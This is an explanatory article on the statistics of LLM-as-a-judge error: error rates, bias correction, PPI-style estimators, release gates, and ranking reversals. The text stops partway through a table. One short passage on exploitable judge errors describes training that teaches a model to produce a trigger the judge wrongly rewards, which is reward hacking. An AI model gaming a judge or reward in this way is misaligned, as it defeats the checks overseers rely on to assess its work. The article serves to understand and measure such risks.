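# How errors in an automated judge's scores carry into later decisions: propagation, worst-case bounds and error budgets

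## Automated judges, the decisions they feed, and the kinds of error

An automated judge is a model that assigns a score or an accept/reject verdict to another system's output. Most judges are large language models that receive a task, an answer and grading instructions, and reply with a number or a word. Developers use them because expert human graders, who still set the standard, are slow and expensive. Research papers also call these judges LLM-as-a-judge, autograders or, in work on training, verifiers, though "verifier" can also mean an ordinary program such as a set of software tests. Judges make mistakes, and the effect of a mistake depends on whether the scores are averaged, compared with a threshold or used to train a model.

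### Scores, verdicts and preferences

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function that takes the samples to evaluate and a context containing instructions, criteria and perhaps some graded examples. Pointwise evaluation gives an absolute assessment of one sample, pairwise evaluation gives a preference between two, and listwise evaluation ranks three or more. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, use "autograder" only for pointwise judges, such as a model that marks an essay from 1 to 5 against a rubric (a written set of criteria). They have little use for pairwise grading when a task has no second response to compare.

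Most of the theory of judge error deals with verdicts, so scores must first be converted to verdicts using a threshold. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which compares judges of source citations, counts any score of 0.5 or more as a pass. Lowering the threshold lets through more good outputs but also more bad ones. Preferences can also be treated as verdicts, since choosing A over B amounts to accepting the statement that A is better.

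### Six uses of a score

The simplest use of a judge's scores is to report an average. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do legal research, adopted GPT-5.4 as its judge partly because its pass rate of 66.3% was close to the 67.7% pass rate from experts' majority votes. Scores can also feed a gate, a decision that depends on whether a score clears a threshold. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines the release gate of a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. A third use is ranking, which needs only the order of the scores. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ranked four models in the same order as human annotators did, although its figures for each model were slightly higher.

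Judges are also used to choose between outputs. A coding system can draft several solutions and return the one with the highest score. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, notes this use among developers of software agents. Judges can also filter training data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, describe pipelines that keep a training example only when enough judges agree on it. In reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, the judge's verdict can be the reward.

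Averages, gates and rankings describe systems whose outputs already exist. Selection, filtering and reward change which outputs are kept or which ones a model goes on to produce, so they also change the mix of outputs on which the judge makes mistakes.

### Measuring a judge

Counting mistakes requires a reference label, which is the verdict that the evaluator treats as true. This label usually comes from human experts, an answer key or a test suite, and it can be wrong. In one set of web-agent runs that Li reanalysed, two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the 84 runs that both labelled.

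Take a judge that sees 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are good by their reference labels:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good output | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Bad output | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The true acceptance rate, s, is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, here 540 of 600, or 0.90. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, here 80 of 400, or 0.20. The judge's discrimination, J, also known as Youden's index, is s − f, which here is 0.70. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge with J = 0 accepts good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about quality. A judge with a negative J accepts bad outputs more often than good ones. This judge is the running example from here on.

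Two more quantities describe the system being judged. The true pass rate, θ, is the share of its outputs that are good, here 0.60. The judged pass rate, p, is the share that the judge accepts, here 0.62. The two happen to be close even though the judge got 140 outputs wrong, because 60 false rejections nearly offset 80 false acceptances. For a system with a true pass rate of 0.20, the same judge would give a p of 0.34.

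Judges with a similar J can err in opposite directions. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 292 merged pieces of code that humans had already labelled. It accepted no bad merges but recognised only 64.6% of the good ones, which gives J = 0.65. Such a judge suits a gate meant to keep out bad outputs, but averaging its verdicts understates the share of outputs that are good.

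Evaluators estimate s and f from a calibration set of outputs that carry both a reference label and a judge verdict. They can then use these rates to estimate θ from p, though the correction becomes unstable when J is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On a calibration set of 164 such pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (s = 0.87) and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 others (f = 0.03). The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, some of which compared one human reviewer with another, a kind of pair absent from the calibration set. Applying error rates measured on one source of outputs to another is called transport, and the study describes the assumption that the rates carry over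 as plausible but untested.

### When "positive" means a failure

Papers report these rates under many names, and what a name means depends on the judge's purpose. Li treats acceptance as the positive result, so his true positive rate is s and his false positive rate is f. Zhang and colleagues treat the judge as a defect detector, so their positive result is a failure. Their reported recall of 2 problem patterns out of 9 means that the gate let the other seven through.

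A judge with many more false negatives than false positives can therefore be either lenient or strict, depending on what "positive" means. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests whether judges spot human rights violations in model responses. It reports that one judge, Fanar, made about fourteen false negatives for every false positive under one prompt. A false negative there is a violation that the judge missed, so Fanar is very lenient. If "positive" had meant acceptance, the same ratio would have described a very strict judge.

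| Term in a paper | Value if "positive" means accepted | Value if "positive" means a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, recall, true positive rate | s | 1 − f |
| Specificity, true negative rate | 1 − f | s |
| False positive rate | f | 1 − s |
| False negative rate | 1 − s | f |

J comes out the same under both conventions.

### Kinds of error

The rates s and f measure how often the judge is wrong, but not which outputs it gets wrong. Suppose the judge in the running example rejects each good answer with a chance of one in ten. This error is random because its probability depends only on whether the output is good or bad. If instead one good answer in ten gives its result as a fraction, and the judge rejects all of those and no other good answers, the true acceptance rate is still 0.90, but the error is systematic because it depends on another property of the output. *Delay, Plateau,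 or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for training, where a model can learn to avoid fractions but can't learn to avoid random rejections.

Asking a judge the same question again does not expose a systematic error. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders. One judge, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts when a pair was repeated in the same order, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position equally often.

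When there are several judges, their errors can be independent or shared. If two judges each accept 20% of bad outputs and err independently, both will accept only 4% of them. If they make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20% and the second judge adds nothing. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it contradicts it. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The sample deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the 51 may reflect doubtful labels, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

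A judge's error rates can also be stable or change with the system under evaluation. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), one judge of mathematical solutions had a false acceptance rate of 32% on the work of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% on the work of a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The stronger model's wrong solutions were more internally consistent, which made them look correct. Li found the same instability in GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 judge whose false acceptance rate ranged from 2% to 69% across 35 coding agents.

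This can happen even when the judge doesn't know whose work it is grading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) traces the effect to the outputs themselves. If a judge fails more often on long records of an agent's actions, s and f will differ between an agent that produces long records and one that produces short ones. Transport fails because a systematic error combined with a different mix of outputs is enough to change the rates.

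### Three meanings of "worst case"

Authors use the phrase "worst case" for three different things, and a bound on one is not in general a bound on another.

The worst case can mean the largest error on any single item. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of a false acceptance as a property of each item instead of a constant of the judge. An average false-acceptance rate f of 0.20 could come from a judge that accepts each bad output one time in five, or from one that accepts the same fifth of bad outputs every time. In the second case, the chance of a false acceptance is 1 for those outputs, and asking the judge again doesn't reduce it.

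"Worst case" can also mean the least favourable error rates that the data allow. Suppose an evaluator observes p = 0.62 and knows that s = 0.90, but knows only that f is between 0.10 and 0.30. The true pass rate could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.65. Statisticians call this range the identified set, meaning all values of the true quantity that are compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Its lower end is the worst case for anyone who wants to certify the system. Ameur and colleagues report sets of this kind when the judge has to score some outputs unlike any in the calibration set.

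The third meaning involves an optimiser, a process that searches for the judge's mistakes. Model training can do this without anyone intending it. If a judge wrongly rewards every answer that contains a certain word, its false acceptance rate may be very low on the model's early outputs, then climb as the model learns to use the word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) calls a systematic false acceptance exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. An error rate measured beforehand on ordinary outputs does not limit the damage in this case.

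### Error budgets and spending budgets

An error budget is the total error tolerated in a pipeline, divided into limits for its separate stages or sources of error. The natural unit is a stage's risk contribution, which is the probability, over all inputs, that the stage lets a wrong result through. This differs from f. In the table above, the judge accepts 20% of bad outputs, but those 80 cases are 8% of all 1,000, so its risk contribution is 0.08. If the team can tolerate wrong results on 10% of inputs, the judge uses 8 of those 10 percentage points.

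Many papers on evaluation use "budget" to refer to resources rather than error. The audit budget in Ameur and colleagues limits how many outputs people will label by hand. In *LLJ Cards*, a documentation template for users of judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) use the heading "Budget" for the fees and computing an evaluation requires. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses the word in a rarer sense, for how much scoring error a conclusion could absorb before it changed, not how much error there is.

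### How accurate current judges are

Most papers report accuracy as agreement, the share of verdicts that match the reference labels, which can make a judge look better than it is. When 90% of outputs are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time even though its J is 0, while the judge in the running example agrees 89% of the time.

This danger also arises in practice. *EJAI* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about data centres and environmental justice, and used two judges to check whether the sources supported 185 claims. The older judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human raters on 90.0% of the claims, GPT-6 Astra agreed with them on 85.1%, and the humans agreed with each other on 88.6%. But the raters marked 9.5% of claims as unsupported, while GPT-4o flagged 3.8% and GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5%. A judge that passed every claim would have matched about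 90.5% of the raters' labels, slightly more than GPT-4o did.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time on pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, but averaged 71% on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related preferences.

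Judging code is harder still when the judge cannot run it. Li showed judges a software problem and a proposed fix, then compared their verdicts with the results of the project's own tests. Across the agents that wrote the fixes, GPT-6 Sol accepted a median of 40% of failed fixes and rejected a median of 22% of working ones. Those medians give a J of about 0.38, compared with 0.70 in the running example and 0.84 for GPT-5.4 in matching items from scientific reviews. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66% of failed fixes.

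## Theory: judge error in an average or a pass/fail decision

### From the true pass rate to the judged one

A judge's acceptances come from two places. It accepts a share s of the good outputs, which make up θ of the total, and a share f of the bad ones, which make up the remaining 1 − θ. Adding the two gives the judged pass rate:

p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + Jθ

The judge in the running example has s = 0.90 and f = 0.20, so J = 0.70. If 80% of a system's outputs are good, this judge accepts 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.76 of all the outputs. Judging more outputs doesn't remove this error, because a larger sample only brings the average closer to 0.76.

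The judged pass rate rises in a straight line from f to s as the true pass rate θ rises from 0 to 1. With this judge, a system that always fails would still score 0.20, and a flawless one would score 0.90. The judged and true rates are equal only at θ = f/(1 − J), here about 0.67, where false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. The judge overstates the pass rate below that point and understates it above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.30, for which the two rates are equal at 0.75. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the raw judged score almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few values of θ.

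The equation holds whether errors are random or systematic. A systematic error changes the average only if it changes s or f. The equation depends only on the values of s and f for the system being evaluated. Those values can differ between systems, which matters most when two systems are compared.

### Undoing the error

Solving the equation for θ gives θ = (p − f)/J. In the example, θ = (0.76 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.80. This is called the Rogan–Gladen estimate, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and f from a calibration set.

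The estimate can fall below 0 or above 1. If this judge accepted only 18% of a system's outputs, the formula would give −0.03. In its comparison of scientific reviews, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* set the result to zero whenever the judged share fell below the false acceptance rate.

Zhang and colleagues met a worse case when they applied the same formula to their food-ordering agent's failures instead of its successes. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the estimated failure rate is zero or negative for any useful judge, so the correction cannot recover any defects. For batches with some flags, they estimated that the true number of defects was roughly three to six times the number flagged. They treat this as only an order-of-magnitude estimate because they measured the judge's recall per type of problem,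 while the formula requires recall per turn of conversation.

### How uncertain the corrected estimate is

The Rogan–Gladen estimate depends on three measured proportions. The judged pass rate p comes from n judged outputs, s comes from the m₁ good items in the calibration set, and f comes from its m₀ bad items. A proportion x measured on k items has a variance of x(1 − x)/k. To combine the three, we need to know how far the estimate moves when each of them is slightly off:

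- If the measured p is 0.01 too high, the estimate rises by 0.01/J.
- If the measured s is 0.01 too high, the estimate falls by about 0.01 × θ/J.
- If the measured f is 0.01 too high, the estimate falls by about 0.01 × (1 − θ)/J.

Squaring these sensitivities, multiplying each by the variance of its proportion and adding the results gives the approximate variance:

Var ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / J²

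Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 judged outputs and a calibration set of 200 randomly chosen outputs, 160 good and 40 bad. With θ = 0.80, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00018, 0.00036 and 0.00016. Dividing their sum by J² = 0.49 gives a variance of 0.0014, so the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 0.074.

However, the 200 human labels are a random sample of the system's outputs. Their plain average would have an interval of ± 0.055, so using the judge and correcting its scores made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues showed that when a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, the corrected estimate cannot beat the human labels at any pass rate unless that accuracy exceeds about 85%, even with an unlimited number of judged outputs. The judge in the running example can at best match the human labels, at a pass rate near 0.57.

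None of the seven judges they measured was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two model responses. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, which they present as an easier task, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. For cases where the evaluator can influence how many good and bad items the calibration set contains, they propose labeling about ten of each, roughly estimating the two error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels between the two kinds to make the interval as short as possible.

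### Why a small J is dangerous

Because J² is in the denominator, a weak judge magnifies every other source of uncertainty. If a judge has s = 0.60 and f = 0.40, then J = 0.20, and an error of 0.01 in p moves the estimate by 0.05. With the same 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels as before, the 95% interval grows from ± 0.074 to ± 0.37, which is too wide for almost any purpose.

J is also an estimate, and the formula divides by it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case in which Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions. The estimated J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so we can't tell from these data whether a higher judged score means a better or a worse system. The paper also cites a 2003 epidemiology result by Greiner, who showed that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared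 error than the raw one. This happens when the correction adds more variance than the squared bias it removes.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method avoids dividing by J. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a general technique for combining a few true labels with many model predictions, and it estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating it into s and f. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved it by adjusting how much weight the predictions receive. For a pass rate, it works as follows:

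1. People label a random sample of the system's outputs. The average of those labels, ȳ, is already an unbiased estimate of θ.
2. The judge scores the same sample, giving an average p_cal, and a much larger set of the system's other outputs, giving p_test.
3. The evaluator computes ȳ + λ(p_test − p_cal), where λ is a weight that is normally between 0 and 1.

Suppose that by luck 166 of the 200 labelled outputs are good, so ȳ = 0.83, and the judge accepts 156 of the 200, so p_cal = 0.78. It accepts a fraction 0.76 of the other outputs. This lower rate suggests that the labelled sample was a little better than the system's usual work, so the estimate should come down. With λ = 1 (the original PPI), the estimate becomes 0.83 + (0.76 − 0.78) = 0.81. This equals the judge's 0.76 plus the 0.05 by which it underrated the labelled sample.

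With λ = 0, the method ignores the judge and returns the human average. PPI++ estimates the best λ between 0 and 1, given by λ = Cov(labels, verdicts) / [(1 + m/n) × Var(verdicts)], where m is the number of human labels. In this example λ is about 0.51 and the estimate is 0.82. For a judge with J = 0, the covariance is zero, so the best λ is also zero. PPI++ with a well-estimated λ is therefore never worse in large samples than using human labels alone, while plain PPI and the Rogan–Gladen estimate can both be worse.

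The table below applies each method's variance formula to the earlier example, with a true pass rate of 0.80, 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels.

| Method | 95% interval, J = 0.70 | 95% interval, J = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ± 0.055 | ± 0.055 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 0.074 | ± 0.37 |
| PPI | ± 0.055 | ± 0.087 |
| PPI++ | ± 0.044 | ± 0.055 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge with a positive J. For pass/fail labels, the best-tuned PPI++ reaches the lowest large-sample variance possible without further assumptions. In their simulations with s = 0.60 and f = 0.40, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

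They then tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged between 414 and 494 comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with each of three rivals, and a random 10% of the human votes served as the calibration set. The estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the average width of a 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, whose widest intervals covered nearly the whole range of possible win rates. A textbook interval from the 41 to 49 human calibration votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, narrower than even the PPI++ intervals, so the judges' votes seem to have added almost no precision.

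Rogan–Gladen intervals can be narrower. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge six older models on Chatbot Arena, their 95% intervals had average widths of 0.18 to 0.27 and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits.

### What each method assumes

Rogan–Gladen allows the calibration set and the outputs under evaluation to have different pass rates, as long as s and f are the same in both. PPI instead assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both, and that average changes with the pass rate even when s and f do not.

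Suppose the evaluator built the calibration set to be half good and half bad, a natural choice for studying a judge's mistakes. The judge accepts 0.55 of that set, so its average error there is +0.05. On a system with a true pass rate of 0.80, the judge accepts 0.76, so its average error is −0.04. PPI subtracts 0.05 from 0.76 and gets 0.71, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 0.80. PPI++ does worse than PPI here because it gives some weight to the calibration set's pass rate of 0.50. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that held the system's pass rate at 0.50 and varied the calibration set's from 0.25 to 0.75.

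PPI++ is the better choice if the human labels are a fresh random sample of the outputs under evaluation. If the labels come from an older or deliberately balanced set, only Rogan–Gladen can give a correct estimate, and only if the judge's error rates on that set also hold for the outputs under evaluation.

With either method, the interval has to account for uncertainty from both the calibration set and the judged outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resampled its 82 papers, drew new values of s and f from the range its calibration set made plausible, and recomputed the corrected estimate. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

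### A release gate with an imperfect judge

A gate requires good evidence that the failure rate is below some tolerance, but not an exact pass rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the system's failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and it approves release only if the data make that assumption implausible. At a significance level of 5%, a system whose failure rate equals the tolerance has a 5% chance of being released by mistake. The paper counts a failure as the positive result.

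The first step turns the tolerated failure rate, α, into a threshold on the judge's flags. The judge flags a share 1 − s of good outputs and 1 − f of bad ones, so a system exactly at the tolerance would have this share flagged:

α′ = (1 − s) + Jα

For the judge in the running example and a tolerance of 10%, α′ = 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.17. A team that compared the judge's flag rate directly with 10% would reject nearly every system, because this judge flags 10% of even a flawless system's outputs.

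The second step lowers the threshold to allow for chance. It must cover chance in the judged outputs and in the estimates of s and f. At 5% significance, the judged failure rate must fall below:

α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²f(1 − f)/m₀ + (1 − α)²s(1 − s)/m₁]

Suppose the team has 10,000 judged outputs and a calibration set of 50 bad and 150 good items, on which it measures s = 0.90 and f = 0.20. The terms under the square root are then:

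| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judged outputs | 0.000014 | 3% |
| 50 bad calibration items | 0.000032 | 6% |
| 150 good calibration items | 0.000486 | 91% |

The square root of the total is 0.023, so the safety margin is 1.645 × 0.023 = 0.038. To pass, a system's judged failure rate must be below 0.170 − 0.038, or about 13.2%. This corresponds to a true failure rate of (0.132 − 0.10)/0.70, or about 4.6%. A system needs a true failure rate this low to have even odds of passing, although the nominal tolerance is 10%.

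Almost all of this margin comes from uncertainty in estimating s and f from the human labels. If the team knew both exactly, the cut-off would be 16.4%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 9.1%. Doubling the judged outputs to 20,000 would raise the cut-off by only about 0.03 percentage points. Labelling 600 good items instead of 150 would raise the cut-off to 14.9%, or a true failure rate of 7.0%. The good items matter most because a system near the tolerance produces mostly good outputs, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate applies to 90% of the judged outputs.

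It is worth asking whether the judge helps here at all. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen outputs and the team ignored the judge, the same kind of test would approve any system with an observed failure rate below about 6.5%. That is an easier target than 4.6%. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test is more likely than a human-only test to approve a good system, given a random calibration sample. Writing R for the system's true failure rate, the condition is:

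J² > [α²f(1 − f)/R + (1 − α)²s(1 − s)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

For the running example with R = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 2.3. J² can't exceed 1, so no amount of judging would make this judge worthwhile at this gate. A judge with s = 0.99 and f = 0.05 would meet the condition, with 0.88 on the left and 0.38 on the right.

### The price of not knowing the error rates

Feng and colleagues tested the procedure on two collections of toxic or hateful comments and on SafeRLHF. For the comments, small language models acted as classifiers and a larger one judged them. For SafeRLHF, Llama models judged the safety of responses from Alpaca-7B. The rate of mistaken releases stayed at the intended 5%. The procedure approved good systems more often than the human-only test did, but only when the judge was accurate. Tests based on PPI usually did better than either, especially with poor judges.

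All of the practical methods fell well short of an "oracle" version of the test that uses the judge's true error rates, a difference the paper calls the Oracle Gap. The paper describes its guarantee against mistaken releases as valid for finite samples, but the theorem includes an extra error term that shrinks only as the samples grow, so the 5% is approximate when the calibration set contains few failures. The guarantee can also fail if the team uses the same labels to choose its judge and to calibrate it.

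Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, explain the gap with two formulas. Both depend on the squared correlation between human labels and judge verdicts:

ρ² = J²θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

The quantity ρ² is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. With m human labels and n judged outputs, the human labels alone give a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. If the judge's error rates are known, the best use of the judge divides this variance by 1 + (n/m)ρ², which grows without limit as n grows. If the error rates have to be estimated from the same labels, using the judge multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ²n/(m + n), which never falls below 1 − ρ².

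In the running example, ρ² is 0.43 at a true pass rate of 0.80. With 10,000 judged outputs, the 95% interval would be ± 0.012 if the judge's error rates were known. When they are estimated from 200 human labels, the interval is ± 0.042, only slightly narrower than the ± 0.044 from 1,000 judged outputs and the same number of labels.

Partial knowledge of the error rates should therefore help. Shen and colleagues estimate θ, s and f together but restrict s and f to ranges that the calibration labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces variance. Their method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Fixing an error rate at a wrong value is riskier, because collecting more data does not remove the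 resulting bias. When failures are rare, the value of s matters most, for the same reason that the margin at the gate depended mostly on the good calibration items.

### The factor-of-two limit

The floor of 1 − ρ² also limits how many human labels a judge can replace. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that no unbiased method can make m human labels worth more than m/(1 − ρ²) labels, however many outputs the judge scores. They define a judge as weaker than the model it scores if its agreement with the reference labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true pass rate. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so correction can at most double the effective number of human labels.

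The reason is that a judge like this makes at least as many mistakes as the model makes failures, so the mistakes obscure the failures it should be finding. The running example shows the effect:

| True pass rate | Judge's agreement with labels | ρ² | Value of each human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 1.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 1.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

Only the last row meets the condition for the limit. In that row, the judge flags 13.5% of outputs, and fewer than a third of the flagged outputs are real failures. The judge agrees with the labels most often in this row but saves the fewest labels. In an extreme case, if a system's true pass rate is 0.90, a judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones would estimate that system's pass rate exactly and agree with 82% of the labels, but it would save no labels.

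Dorner and colleagues measured the best possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The gain was below two, and often far below, except when a judge assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses, the gain with GPT-4 as the judge was below two for all six models. These models are now old, but the mathematical limit depends on the judge's strength relative to the model it judges, not on how recent either model is.

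The limit applies to pass/fail scores, to human labels drawn uniformly at random, and to unbiased methods that use only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the prompts. It assumes that the evaluator has no other information about s and f. If the judge reports a probability instead of a verdict, the proof of a similar limit covers only PPI-type estimates. In the paper's test on MMLU, probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B were more useful than its verdicts, but the gain stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

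The most promising way around the limit is to choose a task that is much easier to judge than to do. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. At a true pass rate of 0.80, a judge with s = 0.98 and f = 0.02 would make each human label worth about 8.5 labels. Labelling separate groups of outputs at different rates may also help, though in the paper it rarely gained more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

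## Theory: judge error in comparisons between systems

If a judge's errors raise or lower two systems' scores by the same amount, both scores are wrong but the order of the systems stays the same. Errors that shift one system's score more than the other's can distort the comparison.

### When both systems face the same error rates

Suppose two systems have true pass rates θ₁ and θ₂, and the judge has the same s and f on both. Subtracting one judged pass rate from the other cancels f:

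p₁ − p₂ = (f + Jθ₁) − (f + Jθ₂) = J(θ₁ − θ₂)

If J is positive, the better system still gets the higher judged rate, but the judged gap is only J times the true gap. The judge in the running example turns true pass rates of 0.80 and 0.70 into judged rates of 0.76 and 0.69, so a 10-point lead looks like a 7-point lead. Because a smaller gap is harder to tell from chance, an evaluator would need about 2.2 times as many outputs per system to detect this lead with the judge as with human labels. Dividing the judged gap by J recovers the true gap.

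Judges that choose between two responses shrink gaps in a similar way. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a quality score and each judge a discrimination parameter, γ, which multiplies the difference between two models' scores. If one model's score is higher by 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers that model 88% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. Both judges favour the better model, but pooling their votes as if they had the same γ biases the estimated scores. In simulations, 95% intervals from pooled votes contained the true scores less often as comparisons accumulated, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

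Random judge errors change a ranking little when they occur at similar rates across systems. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of model safety across countries, randomly flipped its judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, using error rates based on observed disagreements. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

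### When the error rates differ

Now suppose the evaluator measures s₀ and f₀ on a calibration set, but the judge's actual rates on system 1 are s₁ and f₁. The judged pass rate is p₁ = θ₁s₁ + (1 − θ₁)f₁, and the Rogan–Gladen correction turns it into (p₁ − f₀)/J₀. Subtracting the true rate θ₁ leaves the error that remains however many outputs the judge scores:

B₁ = [θ₁(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − θ₁)(f₁ − f₀)] / J₀

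Ameur and colleagues call this the transport bias. It is zero only if the judge's rates carry over or the two terms happen to cancel. A change in s matters most for a strong system, a change in f matters most for a weak one, and a small J₀ magnifies both effects.

In the following example, the calibration set gave s₀ = 0.90 and f₀ = 0.20, but the judge accepts only 80% of system 1's good outputs:

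| | True pass rate | s | f | Judged pass rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| System 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The bias for system 1 is 0.80 × (−0.10)/0.70, or about −0.114, which is enough to put the better system second. When θ₁ is greater than θ₂, the order reverses exactly when

B₂ − B₁ > θ₁ − θ₂

Here the left side is 0.114 and the right side is 0.10. When the true lead is smaller, a smaller difference in the error rates can reverse the order. For example, if system 2 had a true pass rate of 0.78, the order would reverse even if the judge accepted 88% of system 1's good outputs.

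The correction subtracts the same f₀ from every judged rate and divides by the same J₀, so it never changes the ranking of the systems and cannot fix a wrong one.

A different mix of outputs is enough to produce this reversal. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of short good outputs and 70% of long ones. If 20% of the good outputs in the calibration set are long, s₀ is 0.90. If 60% of system 1's good outputs are long, s₁ is 0.80. Ameur and colleagues point out that taking the majority of several verdicts can widen the gap in acceptance rates between kinds of output. With three independent calls, an acceptance rate of 0.95 rises to 0.99, but a rate of 0.40 falls to 0.35.

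A judge can agree with most of the reference labels and still rank systems wrongly. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge that agrees with a share r of the labels can overstate or understate a system's pass rate by as much as 1 − r. Without further assumptions, judge error could therefore reverse the order of two systems unless the gap between them is wider than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, that threshold is 20 percentage points, while leading models often differ by only a few. Dorner and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, the order will be right if the bias of every estimate is less than half the smallest gap between any two systems.

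### Reversals among web agents

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, then compared the labels with judges' verdicts. On two of the tests in the collection, a judge based on GPT-4o reversed the experts' order of two agents:

| Test | Agent | Success rate, experts | Success rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
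| WebArena | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% |
| WorkArena++ | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 11.5% |
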